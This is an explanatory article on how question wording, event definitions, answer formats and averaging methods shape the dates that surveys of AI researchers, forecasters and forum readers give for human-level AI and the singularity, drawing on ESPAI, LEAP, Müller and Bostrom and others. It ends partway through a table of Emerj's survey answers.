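# How question wording, answer formats and averaging shape survey dates for the singularity and AI takeoff

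## What surveys of AI arrival dates ask, and the terms they use

Surveys of AI arrival dates record when people expect machines to match or overtake human abilities. Researchers and hobbyists have run them since 1972, among computer scientists, conference audiences, experienced forecasters and readers of web forums. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, last updated January 2024), a catalogue by the research group AI Impacts, lists 20 of them. Twelve give a year by which the typical respondent saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, and those years range from 2035 to 2074.

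Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some reflects the years between surveys. But wording alone can produce a wider gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts collected from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. One randomly chosen group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and its pooled forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another group considered every *occupation* instead, and its pooled forecast reached 50% in 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, although both groups came from the same pool and answered in the same three weeks.

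### Singularity, takeoff and human-level AI

"Human-level AI" is the loosest of the common terms. AI Impacts points out that it doesn't specify whether the machine must work at human cost, or how closely it must resemble a person. The survey behind the two dates above, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), therefore replaces it with two narrower events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

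The *singularity* is a point after which AI-driven change is so fast or so deep that prediction breaks down. Survey writers often use the word without defining it, so two respondents who give the same year may have different events in mind. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level, and it is fast if it takes months or a few years. Respondents answer a takeoff question with a length of time and the other questions with a date. Someone can expect human-level AI soon and a takeoff lasting decades, or human-level AI much later and a fast takeoff, and a single "singularity year" doesn't show which.

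### Reading a forecast as a curve

Most of the better surveys ask for probabilities as well as dates, and the results usually appear as a curve. Take an imaginary respondent who gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2032, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. On graph paper, with years along the bottom and probability from 0 to 100% up the side, these answers make three dots that climb from lower left to upper right. A smooth line through the dots is the person's *cumulative curve*: its height above any year is the probability that the event has happened by then. The line can flatten but it can never fall, because an event that has happened by 2045 has also happened by 2090. (People do get this wrong. Grace and colleagues threw out 555 answers in which the probabilities went down over time.)

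A *percentile* is the year in which the curve reaches a given probability. For this respondent, the 10th percentile is 2032, the 50th (the *median year*) is 2045, and the 90th is 2090. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the event never happens, their curve levels off at 80%, so it has no 90th percentile.

For a group, "median year" can also mean the middle of the respondents' answers. Suppose two more respondents have personal median years of 2035 and 2120. The middle answer of the three is 2045, but the average is about 2067 because the one late answer pulls it later. The same thing happened in a survey that the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, where the middle answer for a 50% chance was 2040 and the average was 2081. Respondents could choose years as late as 5000, but none before the year of the survey. For ESPAI's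 headline dates, Grace and colleagues instead averaged all the respondents' curves and reported the year at which the averaged curve crosses 50%.

### Event, answer and processing

Two surveys can report different dates even if their respondents hold identical views. One reason is that surveys ask about different events. In the wording AI Impacts reproduces, a 1972 survey asked about a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level", a 2006 survey about computers that "simulate every aspect of human intelligence", and a 2009 survey about a system that passes the Turing test. A machine could pass for human in typed conversation long before it could simulate every aspect of a human mind.

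Another cause is the answer format. At AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, participants chose from a list of periods. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% picked "more than 50 years" and 41% picked "never". The median answer is therefore after 2056, and later analysis can't narrow it down, because people who expected 2060 and people who expected 2300 would have picked the same option.

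Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) separates two steps between ESPAI's raw answers and its published curve: fitting a continuous curve to each person's few points, and combining the curves. Both steps involve judgment calls, as does handling the answer "never". Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their averages, although 28 of their 170 respondents gave one when asked for the year of 90% probability. Grace and colleagues kept theirs in 2023 and entered them as 100 million years. Leaving these answers out makes a group look more confident that the event will come than it is.

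### Framing effects and wording effects

Writers in this field tend to call all such differences "framing effects". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists "significant framing effects" among the limitations of expert surveys, and Grace and colleagues use the term for several of their own results. In psychology the term has a narrower meaning, which is that people choose differently when the same information is described in different ways. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose 1981 paper Grace and colleagues cite, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safe option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as "400 people will die". Both descriptions give the same outcome, so a consistent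 person should choose the same way both times.

The strict definition requires that sameness, and many comparisons between AI surveys lack it. In the discussion under *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer admits borrowing the term from AI Impacts and others before checking what psychologists mean by it, and concludes that it did not fit that case. "Wording effect" is a safer name for the wider class of differences in answers caused by how a question is phrased.

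The two kinds of effect justify different conclusions. If two versions of a question carry the same information and the answers still differ, then at least one set of answers misstates what people believe, or they had no settled belief. If the versions describe different events, both sets of answers may be sincere and consistent. ESPAI comes close to the first case when it asks some respondents for probabilities by fixed years and others for years at fixed probabilities, since a person with a definite probability curve in mind could use it to answer either version. It is less clear which kind of effect explains the gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the ESPAI paper, say it would seem to be a framing effect insofar as the two definitions pick out the same event, but they call the relationship between "tasks"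 and "occupations" debatable.

### From Michie's poll to Müller and Bostrom

The oldest survey in the catalogue is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. AI Impacts (2015) could not establish whether Michie ran it. Respondents estimated how long it would take to build a system with adult human intelligence. They apparently chose among 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years, so anyone whose estimate was 35 years would have had to answer 20 or 50.

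Müller and Bostrom print the survey's results as percentages (0, 1, 17, 19 and 25), but these add up to only 62. They look much more like head counts, with five of the 67 people missing. If so, 44 of 62 respondents, or 71%, expected a wait of 50 years or longer. That fits Grace's remark in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that almost three quarters of the predictions had not been proved wrong by then. The median answer would be 50 years, or 2022.

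In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein ran a far more casual survey, in which he asked one question online: "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* (2014) records 888 responses from "friends" of an unspecified kind, about half of whom expected this to happen before 2050. Klein's survey had more respondents than any other in the catalogue until ESPAI's 2023 round, but almost nothing is known about them.

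*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a detailed survey of just 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. Respondents dated four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human intelligence. They gave one set of dates for ordinary funding and another for a massive increase. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, adapted the method from several earlier studies of expert judgment outside AI, in particular one on how airborne particles affect the climate.

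For each milestone, participants gave years at 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confidence, along with a "best guess". AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* treats the best guess as a median (50%) year, which seems to be what all but one participant meant by it. For the Turing test, the median answers across participants were 2020 at 10%, 2040 at 50% and 2075 at 90%.

LessWrong, a web forum whose members discuss rationality and AI, began surveying its readers in the same year. Several of its surveys asked which year the singularity would occur, using that word. The results show what enthusiasts expect, since the respondents are readers of the site who choose to fill in a long questionnaire.

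In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups and received 170 responses. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in the 2012 AGI conferences, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom avoided existing terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because they worried that these would tie the questionnaire to particular camps and put some experts off. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a system that does most human professions at least as well as a typical human. ESPAI later used the same name for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans, so "HLMI" refers to different events in the two surveys.

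Respondents picked the years by which HLMI, under this less demanding definition, would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, or ticked "never". They also estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30. The survey was one of the first to ask experts separately about the speed of takeoff.

### ESPAI and LEAP

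Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led ESPAI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The paper that she and her colleagues published in October 2025 covers the rounds up to 2023. Those rounds surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 the team chose a random half of the authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it included all authors at six venues, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and sent each a private link and an offer of $50. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to reduce self-selection by people with strong views on the singularity. The 2,778 who took part were about 15% of those the team reached.

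Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. The survey software assigned questions at random, so the question about all tasks drew 1,714 usable answers and the one about all occupations drew 774. Each person who gave dates for individual skills, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, did so for four out of 39. The software also split respondents evenly between the two probability formats and kept each person in the same format throughout.

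Randomly assigning questions shortens the survey and, more importantly, tests how the questions affect the answers. If Klein's friends and the AGI-09 participants give different dates, the reason could be the people, the year or the question, and the data can't separate these explanations. When researchers are randomly assigned a version, the groups differ only by chance, so a large difference between their answers must come from the versions. Most of the firm evidence about wording in this field exists because Grace's team built the survey this way. But the survey assigns whole blocks of questions, so when two blocks differ in several respects, randomisation can show that the combination affects answers but not which difference is responsible.

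The newest survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in 2025 and sends monthly questionnaires to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of accurate prediction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives LEAP's purpose as mapping the full range of views about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. ESPAI draws a fresh sample each time, so a shift between rounds may partly reflect who answered. LEAP can follow individuals over time, and 264 experts and superforecasters completed both its first wave, in summer 2025, and its eighth, in April and May 2026.

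The year alone can also mislead readers of that eighth wave's results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then gave a year assuming that this happens. The median expert put the probability at 80% and, under that assumption, gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The heading above the result mentions 2050 without the assumption. Someone with exactly these views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 50% chance by about 2057.

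## Choosing and defining the event to be dated

ESPAI gives the best measurement of how far a definition can move a date, because it randomly assigned respondents to one of two definitions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces the wording. The HLMI group read about "every task", and the FAOL group read about the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines "could be built to carry out the task" in any of them. Both versions included instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and the reminder "Think feasibility, not adoption."

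The FAOL question describes an occupation as a "task". If this wording is taken literally, machines that beat people at every task also beat them at every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. But in every ESPAI round with published results, respondents have put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI.

| Survey round | HLMI: year of 50% chance | FAOL: year of 50% chance | Gap in years |
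|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These are the years in which the averaged curves of Grace and colleagues cross 50%. Older write-ups give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round. The team later changed some code and improved its data cleaning, which moved the date by a year. AI Impacts listed the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon" on 31 October 2025 and doesn't appear to have published them since, so the 2023 figures are still the latest.

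The choice of event affects the trend as well as the date. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Over the next fourteen months both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48. Someone who followed only the HLMI question until 2022 would think that researchers had barely changed their minds, while someone who followed only FAOL would think they had become much more sceptical.

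Respondents reliably date FAOL later than HLMI, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The 2023 forecasts give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, a gap of only ten years, which widens at higher probabilities. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for years up to about half a century ahead. For these respondents, a 50% date in 2116 comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the years they were asked about. This probably helps explain why the FAOL date changes so much between survey rounds.

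Other methods give dates closer to HLMI than to FAOL. ESPAI respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Projecting that pace forward gives a median of 19 more years, against 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues also list several judgment-based forecasts of AGI or of "transformative" AI (AI with a very large effect on society). Their median years at the time of the survey ranged from 2039 to 2060, all earlier than the FAOL median. None of those forecasters was dating the automation of every occupation, so this doesn't make the HLMI date of 2047 the better answer.

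### Why the dates for occupations are so late

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap. The two questions differ in more than the noun they use, and random assignment of whole blocks can't isolate a cause. But other numbers from the survey make some explanations much less likely than others.

Only the HLMI group was told to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars, pandemics or a collapse in research funding. The published forecasts permit a rough test of whether this explains the difference between them. A straight line between the HLMI forecast's 10% and 50% points gives a probability of about 30% by 2037, while the FAOL forecast gives 10% by the same year. If disruption explained the whole difference, it would have to delay the milestone past 2037 in two-thirds of the futures in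 which machines would otherwise have reached it by then. AI researchers seem unlikely to expect that much disruption, and many of them probably didn't read the instruction closely enough for it to affect their answers.

The order of the questions may better explain why respondents gave later dates for FAOL than for HLMI. Before dating FAOL, they dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and dated that too. Having just given a late date for a hard case, they could hardly give an earlier one for all occupations. The HLMI question did not prompt respondents to think of the hardest task.

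There is some evidence that the HLMI group didn't think of the hardest tasks unprompted. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues report a pooled forecast of 27 years for AI to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, but 24 years for HLMI, which includes every task. This is what we should expect if people answer a question about "every task" by thinking of ordinary ones. It doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because mostly different people produced the two numbers, and solving such problems arguably isn't something human workers can do on demand.

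Another possible explanation, which appears in the preprint but not the journal version, is that respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The answers about which occupation would be automated last count against this. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, which includes AI researchers, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and sports with 39. Building, repair and farm work weren't in the top five. Respondents also gave AI an even chance of being able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, well before the pooled date for HLMI. If they had seen physical work as the obstacle, they would probably have given wiring a much later date and named electricians more often among the last human workers.

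The FAOL group may also have dated adoption, despite the reminder. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility based on their question testing, in which, as AI Impacts describes it, people took the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant. The mistake is easy to make because "full automation of labor" sounds like a state of the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the opposite of what respondents read. Respondents could have made the same mistake while filling in the questionnaire. But adoption would account for the whole gap only if respondents expected people to keep some jobs for decades after machines could do them better and more cheaply. That is conceivable in a few protected professions, but it's a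 strong claim about the economy.

Or perhaps both groups understood their questions well enough and answered sensibly, but the questions were different. In ordinary speech a task is something fairly small with a clear end, and ESPAI's list encourages that reading with items such as folding laundry and transcribing speech. An occupation also involves working out what needs doing and handling cases that nobody planned for. A machine could pass every test on a long list of tasks before it could do the job of a surgeon or chief executive.

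Logically, the definition covers every task, including working out what needs doing. But respondents answer the question they think they have read, and if they take it to cover only well-specified tasks, a later date for occupations is reasonable. A date 69 years later is harder to defend, because machines that beat people at every well-specified task could do much of the research needed to automate the remaining jobs.

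Many respondents also seem to have no settled model of the future. Changing only the answer format, for instance, moves the HLMI date by 17 years. Confusion alone can't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, because it would scatter answers in both directions, and FAOL has come out later three times in a row. But it can make respondents rely heavily on whatever the question supplies, such as a list of occupations that are hard to automate or a word that brings small jobs to mind.

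The most likely explanation is therefore that people read "task" narrowly and that those answering the FAOL questions also consider difficult jobs before giving a date. A future survey could test this at fairly low cost by giving half of each group the lead-in about specific occupations and the other half no lead-in, while keeping the instruction about disruption the same for everyone. It could also ask a few hundred people both questions, one after the other, and have those who gave very different dates explain why.

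Until someone does this, the claim that "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" reflects the answers to only one of two questions that produced different dates. Averaging the two doesn't solve the problem, because Adamczewski's pooled curve reaches 50% in 2073, a date that neither group's forecast supports.

### What other definitions leave open

Other surveys have defined the event differently, and each definition leaves respondents something to interpret. *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020) used shares of the tasks that people are currently paid to do. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts debated threats to humanity, asked participants when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. LEAP's definition is the most detailed. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay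 on whether AGI forecasts can be scored, summarises it as AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

| Survey | Event | What respondents must fill in |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | What counts as a task; whether to beat average or excellent workers |
| ESPAI, FAOL | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | How much of a job's responsibility the machine takes over |
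| Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | How many are "most"; who is "typical"; any limit on cost |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 90% or 99% of the tasks people are now paid to do | How finely to divide work into tasks |
| LEAP | 90% of non-physical work, at the level of the top 10% of professionals, for up to five times the cost | How to measure the 90% |
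| Persuasion Tournament | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | How strict the judge will be |

Müller and Bostrom's definition compares the machine with "a typical human", who can't fly an airliner or remove an appendix. Read literally, it lets a machine match a typical human in most skilled professions without being able to do the work. Respondents presumably took the phrase to mean a typical member of the profession, but the wording doesn't specify this. The definition also sets no limit on cost, so a machine could meet it even if it cost a million dollars a day to do an accountant's work.

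Their median date for a 50% chance was 2040, and ESPAI's first round a few years later gave 2061 for its own, stricter definition of HLMI. A stricter definition should give a later date, but we can't tell how much of the gap it caused, because the two surveys also questioned different people, and one reported the median answer while the other averaged curves. The shared name has added to the confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports ESPAI's 2047 date but describes HLMI in terms of most human professions, so it pairs the date for one event with the definition of another.

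Gruetzemacher's survey allows a cleaner comparison because it covers several thresholds. At three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, the median forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% of them within 50 years, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the forecast time. Both ESPAI questions set the threshold at 100%, so their dates depend on whatever respondents believe will take AI longest, which is the part of the future they know least about. Two people can therefore agree almost entirely about how AI will progress and still give dates decades apart if one of them thinks of something that AI will take much longer to do.

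LEAP's definition avoids this by stopping at 90% and leaving out physical work. It is stricter than ESPAI's on skill, because it specifies the level of the top tenth of workers, whereas "better than human workers" could mean better than an average worker. It is looser on cost, since a machine five times as expensive as a person still counts. LEAP's AGI could therefore come before or after HLMI. Someone who expects robotics to be slow would put it earlier, while someone who thinks machines will reach average competence quickly and then take a long time to match the best professionals could put it later.

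Naming a judge solves a different problem, which is that experts may disagree about whether AGI has arrived, however carefully a survey defines it. If Bostrom is the judge, his public statement settles the question, but the forecast is then partly about him. A participant who expects human-level AI in 2045 but thinks Bostrom will be slow to acknowledge it should give a later year, and readers can't tell how much of that answer reflects expectations about AI rather than about Bostrom. LEAP pairs its definition with the judgment of a majority of its panel, so no single person's standards decide the matter.

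Some definitions bundle two events into one. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, sensibly asked about computers or robots that "can perform all types of jobs as well as humans" separately from superintelligence. But its question about superintelligence concerned machines "that become impossible for humans to control". A person who expects superintelligence in ten years but thinks people will keep it under control has to answer that this event won't happen. The survey then never asks that person for a date, and the published results treat the answer as a prediction about technology, although it was based on an expectation about control.

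### When nobody defines the singularity

These definitions all at least narrow down the event, but the LessWrong question about the year of the singularity gave none. Three respondents might all believe that AI will match humans in 2040, be far beyond them by 2050, and have changed daily life past recognition by 2065. One who takes "singularity" to mean the arrival of human-level AI would answer 2040, one who takes it to mean superintelligence would answer 2050, and one who takes it to mean the transformed world would answer 2065. Their answers would average about 2052, with a spread of 25 years. An analyst would report substantial disagreement about the future, although the three differ only in what they mean by "singularity".

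The word "singularity" has more than one respectable meaning, so nobody in this example has made a mistake. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise it, has long predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. If a survey doesn't say which event it means, two people who accept both of his predictions could give dates 16 years apart.

Defining the singularity as "a point after which prediction breaks down" also leaves the event unclear. The definition doesn't specify whose predictions or about what, and a forecaster can't confirm when the event has happened. If a survey leaves the term undefined, answers can also drift over the years because its popular meaning shifts, even if nobody changes their mind. This may explain part of the change when one LessWrong survey gives an earlier date than the last, but there is no way to tell from the data how much.

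Some compilations create the same problem after the fact. AIMultiple, a technology research site, maintains a widely read collection of more than 8,000 predictions whose title joins two events as "AGI/Singularity". Its sources include the AGI-09 survey, Müller and Bostrom's survey and ESPAI, which all took their headline dates from questions about human-level machines. A chart that pools these dates treats them as forecasts of one event, even though some definitions require machines to match humans in most professions and others in every task. Labelling the chart "singularity" also attributes a singularity forecast to thousands of people who never made one.

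The relabelled dates are also too early by the respondents' own estimates. ESPAI's median answers give a 10% chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. If HLMI arrived in 2047, a straight line between those two points would reach 50% in about 2071. The headline "AI researchers expect the singularity by 2047" is therefore more than two decades too early, even if "singularity" means only vastly superhuman AI. A headline based on FAOL instead would give a date in the next century.

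A compilation should state the wording that respondents read in each survey. An entry that gives only a year and a sample size isn't usable. For example, Goertzel's respondents at AGI-09 dated four separate milestones, so a single "AGI-09" point on a chart doesn't show which one was chosen.

### A word people recognise or an event someone can check

The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published on 8 October 2026, ends its nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". The report has an unusually good record of scoring its own predictions. It counted two of the previous edition's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and it requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. Lee points out that the AGI prediction is the only one without a definition. In a year's time, the report could count it as right or wrong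 on the same facts. Lee contrasts this with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, which forecasts an "automated coder", meaning AI that can take over the coding at an AI company. That is a much smaller event than AGI, and people inside such a company could say fairly confidently whether it had happened.

Precise definitions have drawbacks, though. The trouble over feasibility and adoption suggests that respondents don't read long ones. A definition can also sound exact but be impossible to check. Nobody could check "every task", and a single exception would postpone HLMI indefinitely, so the 90% thresholds are better in this respect, even though they look less tidy.

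Even a precisely defined event may not be the one that matters. When AI Impacts cross-posted its announcement of the 2023 results to LessWrong, a commenter objected that AI could kill everyone before anyone observed HLMI or FAOL, and that progress towards either is weak evidence of how close that danger is. A government worried about unemployment needs a date for adoption, which ESPAI deliberately leaves out. A security agency might care most about a system that automates AI research, even if it can't do physical tasks such as folding laundry.

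The vague word "singularity" is still useful for some purposes. To learn how members of a forum feel about the future, a survey can ask "When will the singularity occur?" and get quick answers from people who recognise the term, some of whom would be put off by a long definition. Those answers measure mood, so they can't show that one group expects a particular technology sooner than another, and nobody will ever be able to score them for accuracy.

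A survey meant to produce forecasts would do better to ask respondents to date two or three checkable events, at least one of them well short of full automation, and then ask which of these, if any, they would call the singularity. This adds one short question and records what each respondent means by the term, which an undefined question does not. A survey that has already run for several rounds, like LessWrong's, could give the old wording to a random tenth of its respondents. Comparing their answers with everyone else's would show how to interpret the earlier rounds.

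## Asking for a single year or a range of years

Respondents who agree on what the event is can still give different kinds of date for it. If a question just asks "what year?", they could give the most likely year, the median year, the average of all the dates they consider possible, or the earliest year they find plausible. The most likely, median and average years would be the same if respondents' uncertainty were symmetrical. Uncertainty about AI rarely is, because the event can't happen before today but could be centuries away.

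AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* describes a survey taken at a 2011 conference of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Participants' median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. The 10% date is 22 years before the 50% date, and the 90% date is 100 years after it.

Now take an imaginary respondent with a similarly lopsided view, who spreads each chance in this table evenly over its period:

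| Period | Chance that the event happens then | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2030s | 30% | 30% |
| 2040s | 20% | 50% |
| 2050s | 15% | 65% |
| 2060s | 10% | 75% |
| 2070s | 8% | 83% |
| 2080s | 5% | 88% |
| 2090s | 4% | 92% |
| 2100 to 2199 | 8% | 100% |

The most likely decade is the 2030s, so this person might answer 2035. The median year is 2050 and the average is 2060. If "earliest plausible" means the year when the running total reaches 10%, the answer is 2033. All four are honest answers to "when will it happen?", and they span 27 years from earliest to latest.

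The average is also sensitive to how the latest dates are spread. If the respondent spreads the last 8% over the thousand years after 2100 instead of over one century, the average jumps to 2096, while the other three answers don't change.

The median is the usual choice because it does not depend on how far away the late dates are, but the survey has to ask for it. The conference survey asked plainly for the year with a 50% chance. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a set of reader polls on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025, asked for "the median year of your distribution" and explained that this meant an even chance of the event happening before or after. The explanation matters because many people have never thought of their opinion as a distribution.

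### The year if it ever happens

A survey question can be ambiguous even when it explicitly asks for a 50% chance. The 2011 LessWrong census asked respondents to choose a year such that the singularity was equally likely to come before or after it, and to leave the answer blank if they didn't think a singularity would ever happen.

Giving a median date is simple for a person who is sure the singularity will come, but a person with doubts has to decide how to count "never". They can assume that the singularity happens and give the year it is equally likely to come before or after, which is a *conditional* date. Or they can count "never" as later than every year and give the year by which the total chance of a singularity reaches 50%, which is an *unconditional* date.

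Respondents' discussion of the census shows that they noticed the problem and handled it in different ways. One added up the chances for each year and got a much later date than the conditional one. Another gave the conditional date because it seemed more informative about when people expected the event. Someone whose total chance was slightly under 50% had no good option, because the running total never reached 50%, but leaving the answer blank would have implied a firm belief in "never".

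To calculate the difference, let *p* be the chance that the event ever happens, and let *F(y)* be the chance that it has happened by year *y*, assuming that it ever does. The unconditional chance by year *y* is *p* × *F(y)*, which reaches 50% when *F(y)* = 0.5 / *p*. Someone who gives the event a 60% chance of ever happening therefore reaches an unconditional 50% only at the 83rd percentile of their conditional dates, since 0.5 / 0.6 is about 0.83.

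If the imaginary respondent's table describes conditional dates, doubts about whether the event will happen at all have these effects:

| Chance that it ever happens | Percentile of the conditional dates | Unconditional 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50th | 2050 |
| 90% | 56th | 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5th | 2058 |
| 70% | 71st | 2066 |
| 60% | 83rd | 2080 |
| 52% | 96th | 2151 |
| Below 50% | None | None |

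Mild doubt about whether the event will ever happen hardly changes the unconditional date, but the date becomes very sensitive as the probability that it happens nears 50%. A respondent who lowers that probability from 60% to 52% moves the date back by 71 years, even without changing their mind about when the event would come. At 49%, there is no date to report, because the chance that the event has happened never reaches 50%.

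*2011 Survey Results* (2011), the organiser's write-up of the census, gives a median of 2080 for the singularity, with a quarter of the answers at 2050 or earlier and a quarter at 2150 or later. It says the singularity had "gotten later" since 2009, when the median was 2067. That may be true, but a different mix of conditional and unconditional answers could produce a 13-year shift by itself.

Many of these respondents had a reason to doubt that the singularity would ever come. The median respondent gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. Some may have expected the singularity to cause the catastrophe, in which case the singularity would still have happened. The conference survey asked participants to assume that no global catastrophe halted progress, but still let them answer "never". Its median of 2050 therefore applies to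 a world without such catastrophes, and someone who expects one should give a later date for the world as it is.

The blank answers probably also make the reported median too early. In a comment on the census results, one reader analysed 822 respondents and found that those with closer ties to LessWrong gave earlier singularity dates and were more likely to give a date at all. The blanks therefore probably came disproportionately from people who would have chosen late years. A later census explicitly asked for the conditional date, which was an improvement, but its results don't continue the earlier series.

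LEAP's eighth wave handled the problem better by separating whether AGI arrives from when it does. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel recognises AGI before 2100, so by the same formula, an overall 50% chance requires a conditional 62.5%. Linear interpolation puts that halfway between the expert's conditional 50% and 75% dates, at about 2057. The Forecasting Research Institute also gives a conditional 25% date of 2039, which means an unconditional 20% chance by that year. Superforecasters had the same median probability and a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional chance by that year is 40%.

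This calculation treats group medians as if they were one person's view. Suppose three panelists give chances and conditional median years of 90% and 2070, 80% and 2040, and 40% and 2050. The group medians are 80% and 2050, a combination none of them gave, and the third panelist's 40% chance is too low for an unconditional median before 2100. The medians may represent the real panel better than they do this one, but checking that would require each panelist's own pair of answers.

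LEAP's condition is also narrower than "if it ever happens", because it excludes every date after 2099. A panelist who thinks AGI may well take until the 22nd century has to leave those years out of the second answer. For the imaginary respondent, this moves the conditional median only from 2050 to 2048. For a serious sceptic, it could move the median by decades, making their answer look much like an optimist's. The probability from the first question distinguishes the two, so quoting the year without it is more misleading than in most surveys.

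### Ranges and how much they cover

A range lets respondents express some uncertainty. In a *free range*, they name two years with no probability attached. In a *stated-confidence range*, they choose two years so that the event has, for example, an 80% chance of falling between them. Surveys for a general audience often use *bands* instead, where respondents pick one period from a list.

A range of years is easy to give but hard to interpret if the question doesn't specify how much probability it should cover. The imaginary respondent could say "2038 to 2070", which covers the middle 50% of the probability, or "2033 to 2095", which covers the middle 80%. A more cautious person with the same beliefs might prefer "2031 to 2137", which covers 90%. A reader would think these ranges came from people with very different levels of certainty. Researchers can't correct for this afterwards, because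 the respondents never said how much probability they meant to include.

Stating the confidence level mostly solves this, but when beliefs are lopsided, "80%" can still describe more than one range. The middle 80% leaves out 10% of the probability at each end. The *shortest* range with 80% of the probability leaves out only late dates, and for the imaginary respondent it runs from 2030 to 2076, ending 19 years earlier than the middle range. A survey that asks for "the range you are 80% sure of" will probably collect both kinds.

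### Bands picked from a list

*When Will We Reach the Singularity?*, by Emerj, a company that researches business uses of AI, reports interviews with 32 researchers with PhDs. It gives the share of answers for some periods, and the rest can be worked out by subtraction. The shares are consistent with 29 answers but not with 32, so three researchers probably didn't answer this question.

| Answer | Share | Probable number of people |
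|---|---|---|
| Up to 2035 | 21% | 6 |
| 2036 to 2060 | 24% | 7 |
| 2061 to 2100 | 17% | 5 |
| After 2100 | 17% | 5 |
| Likely never | 21% | 6 |

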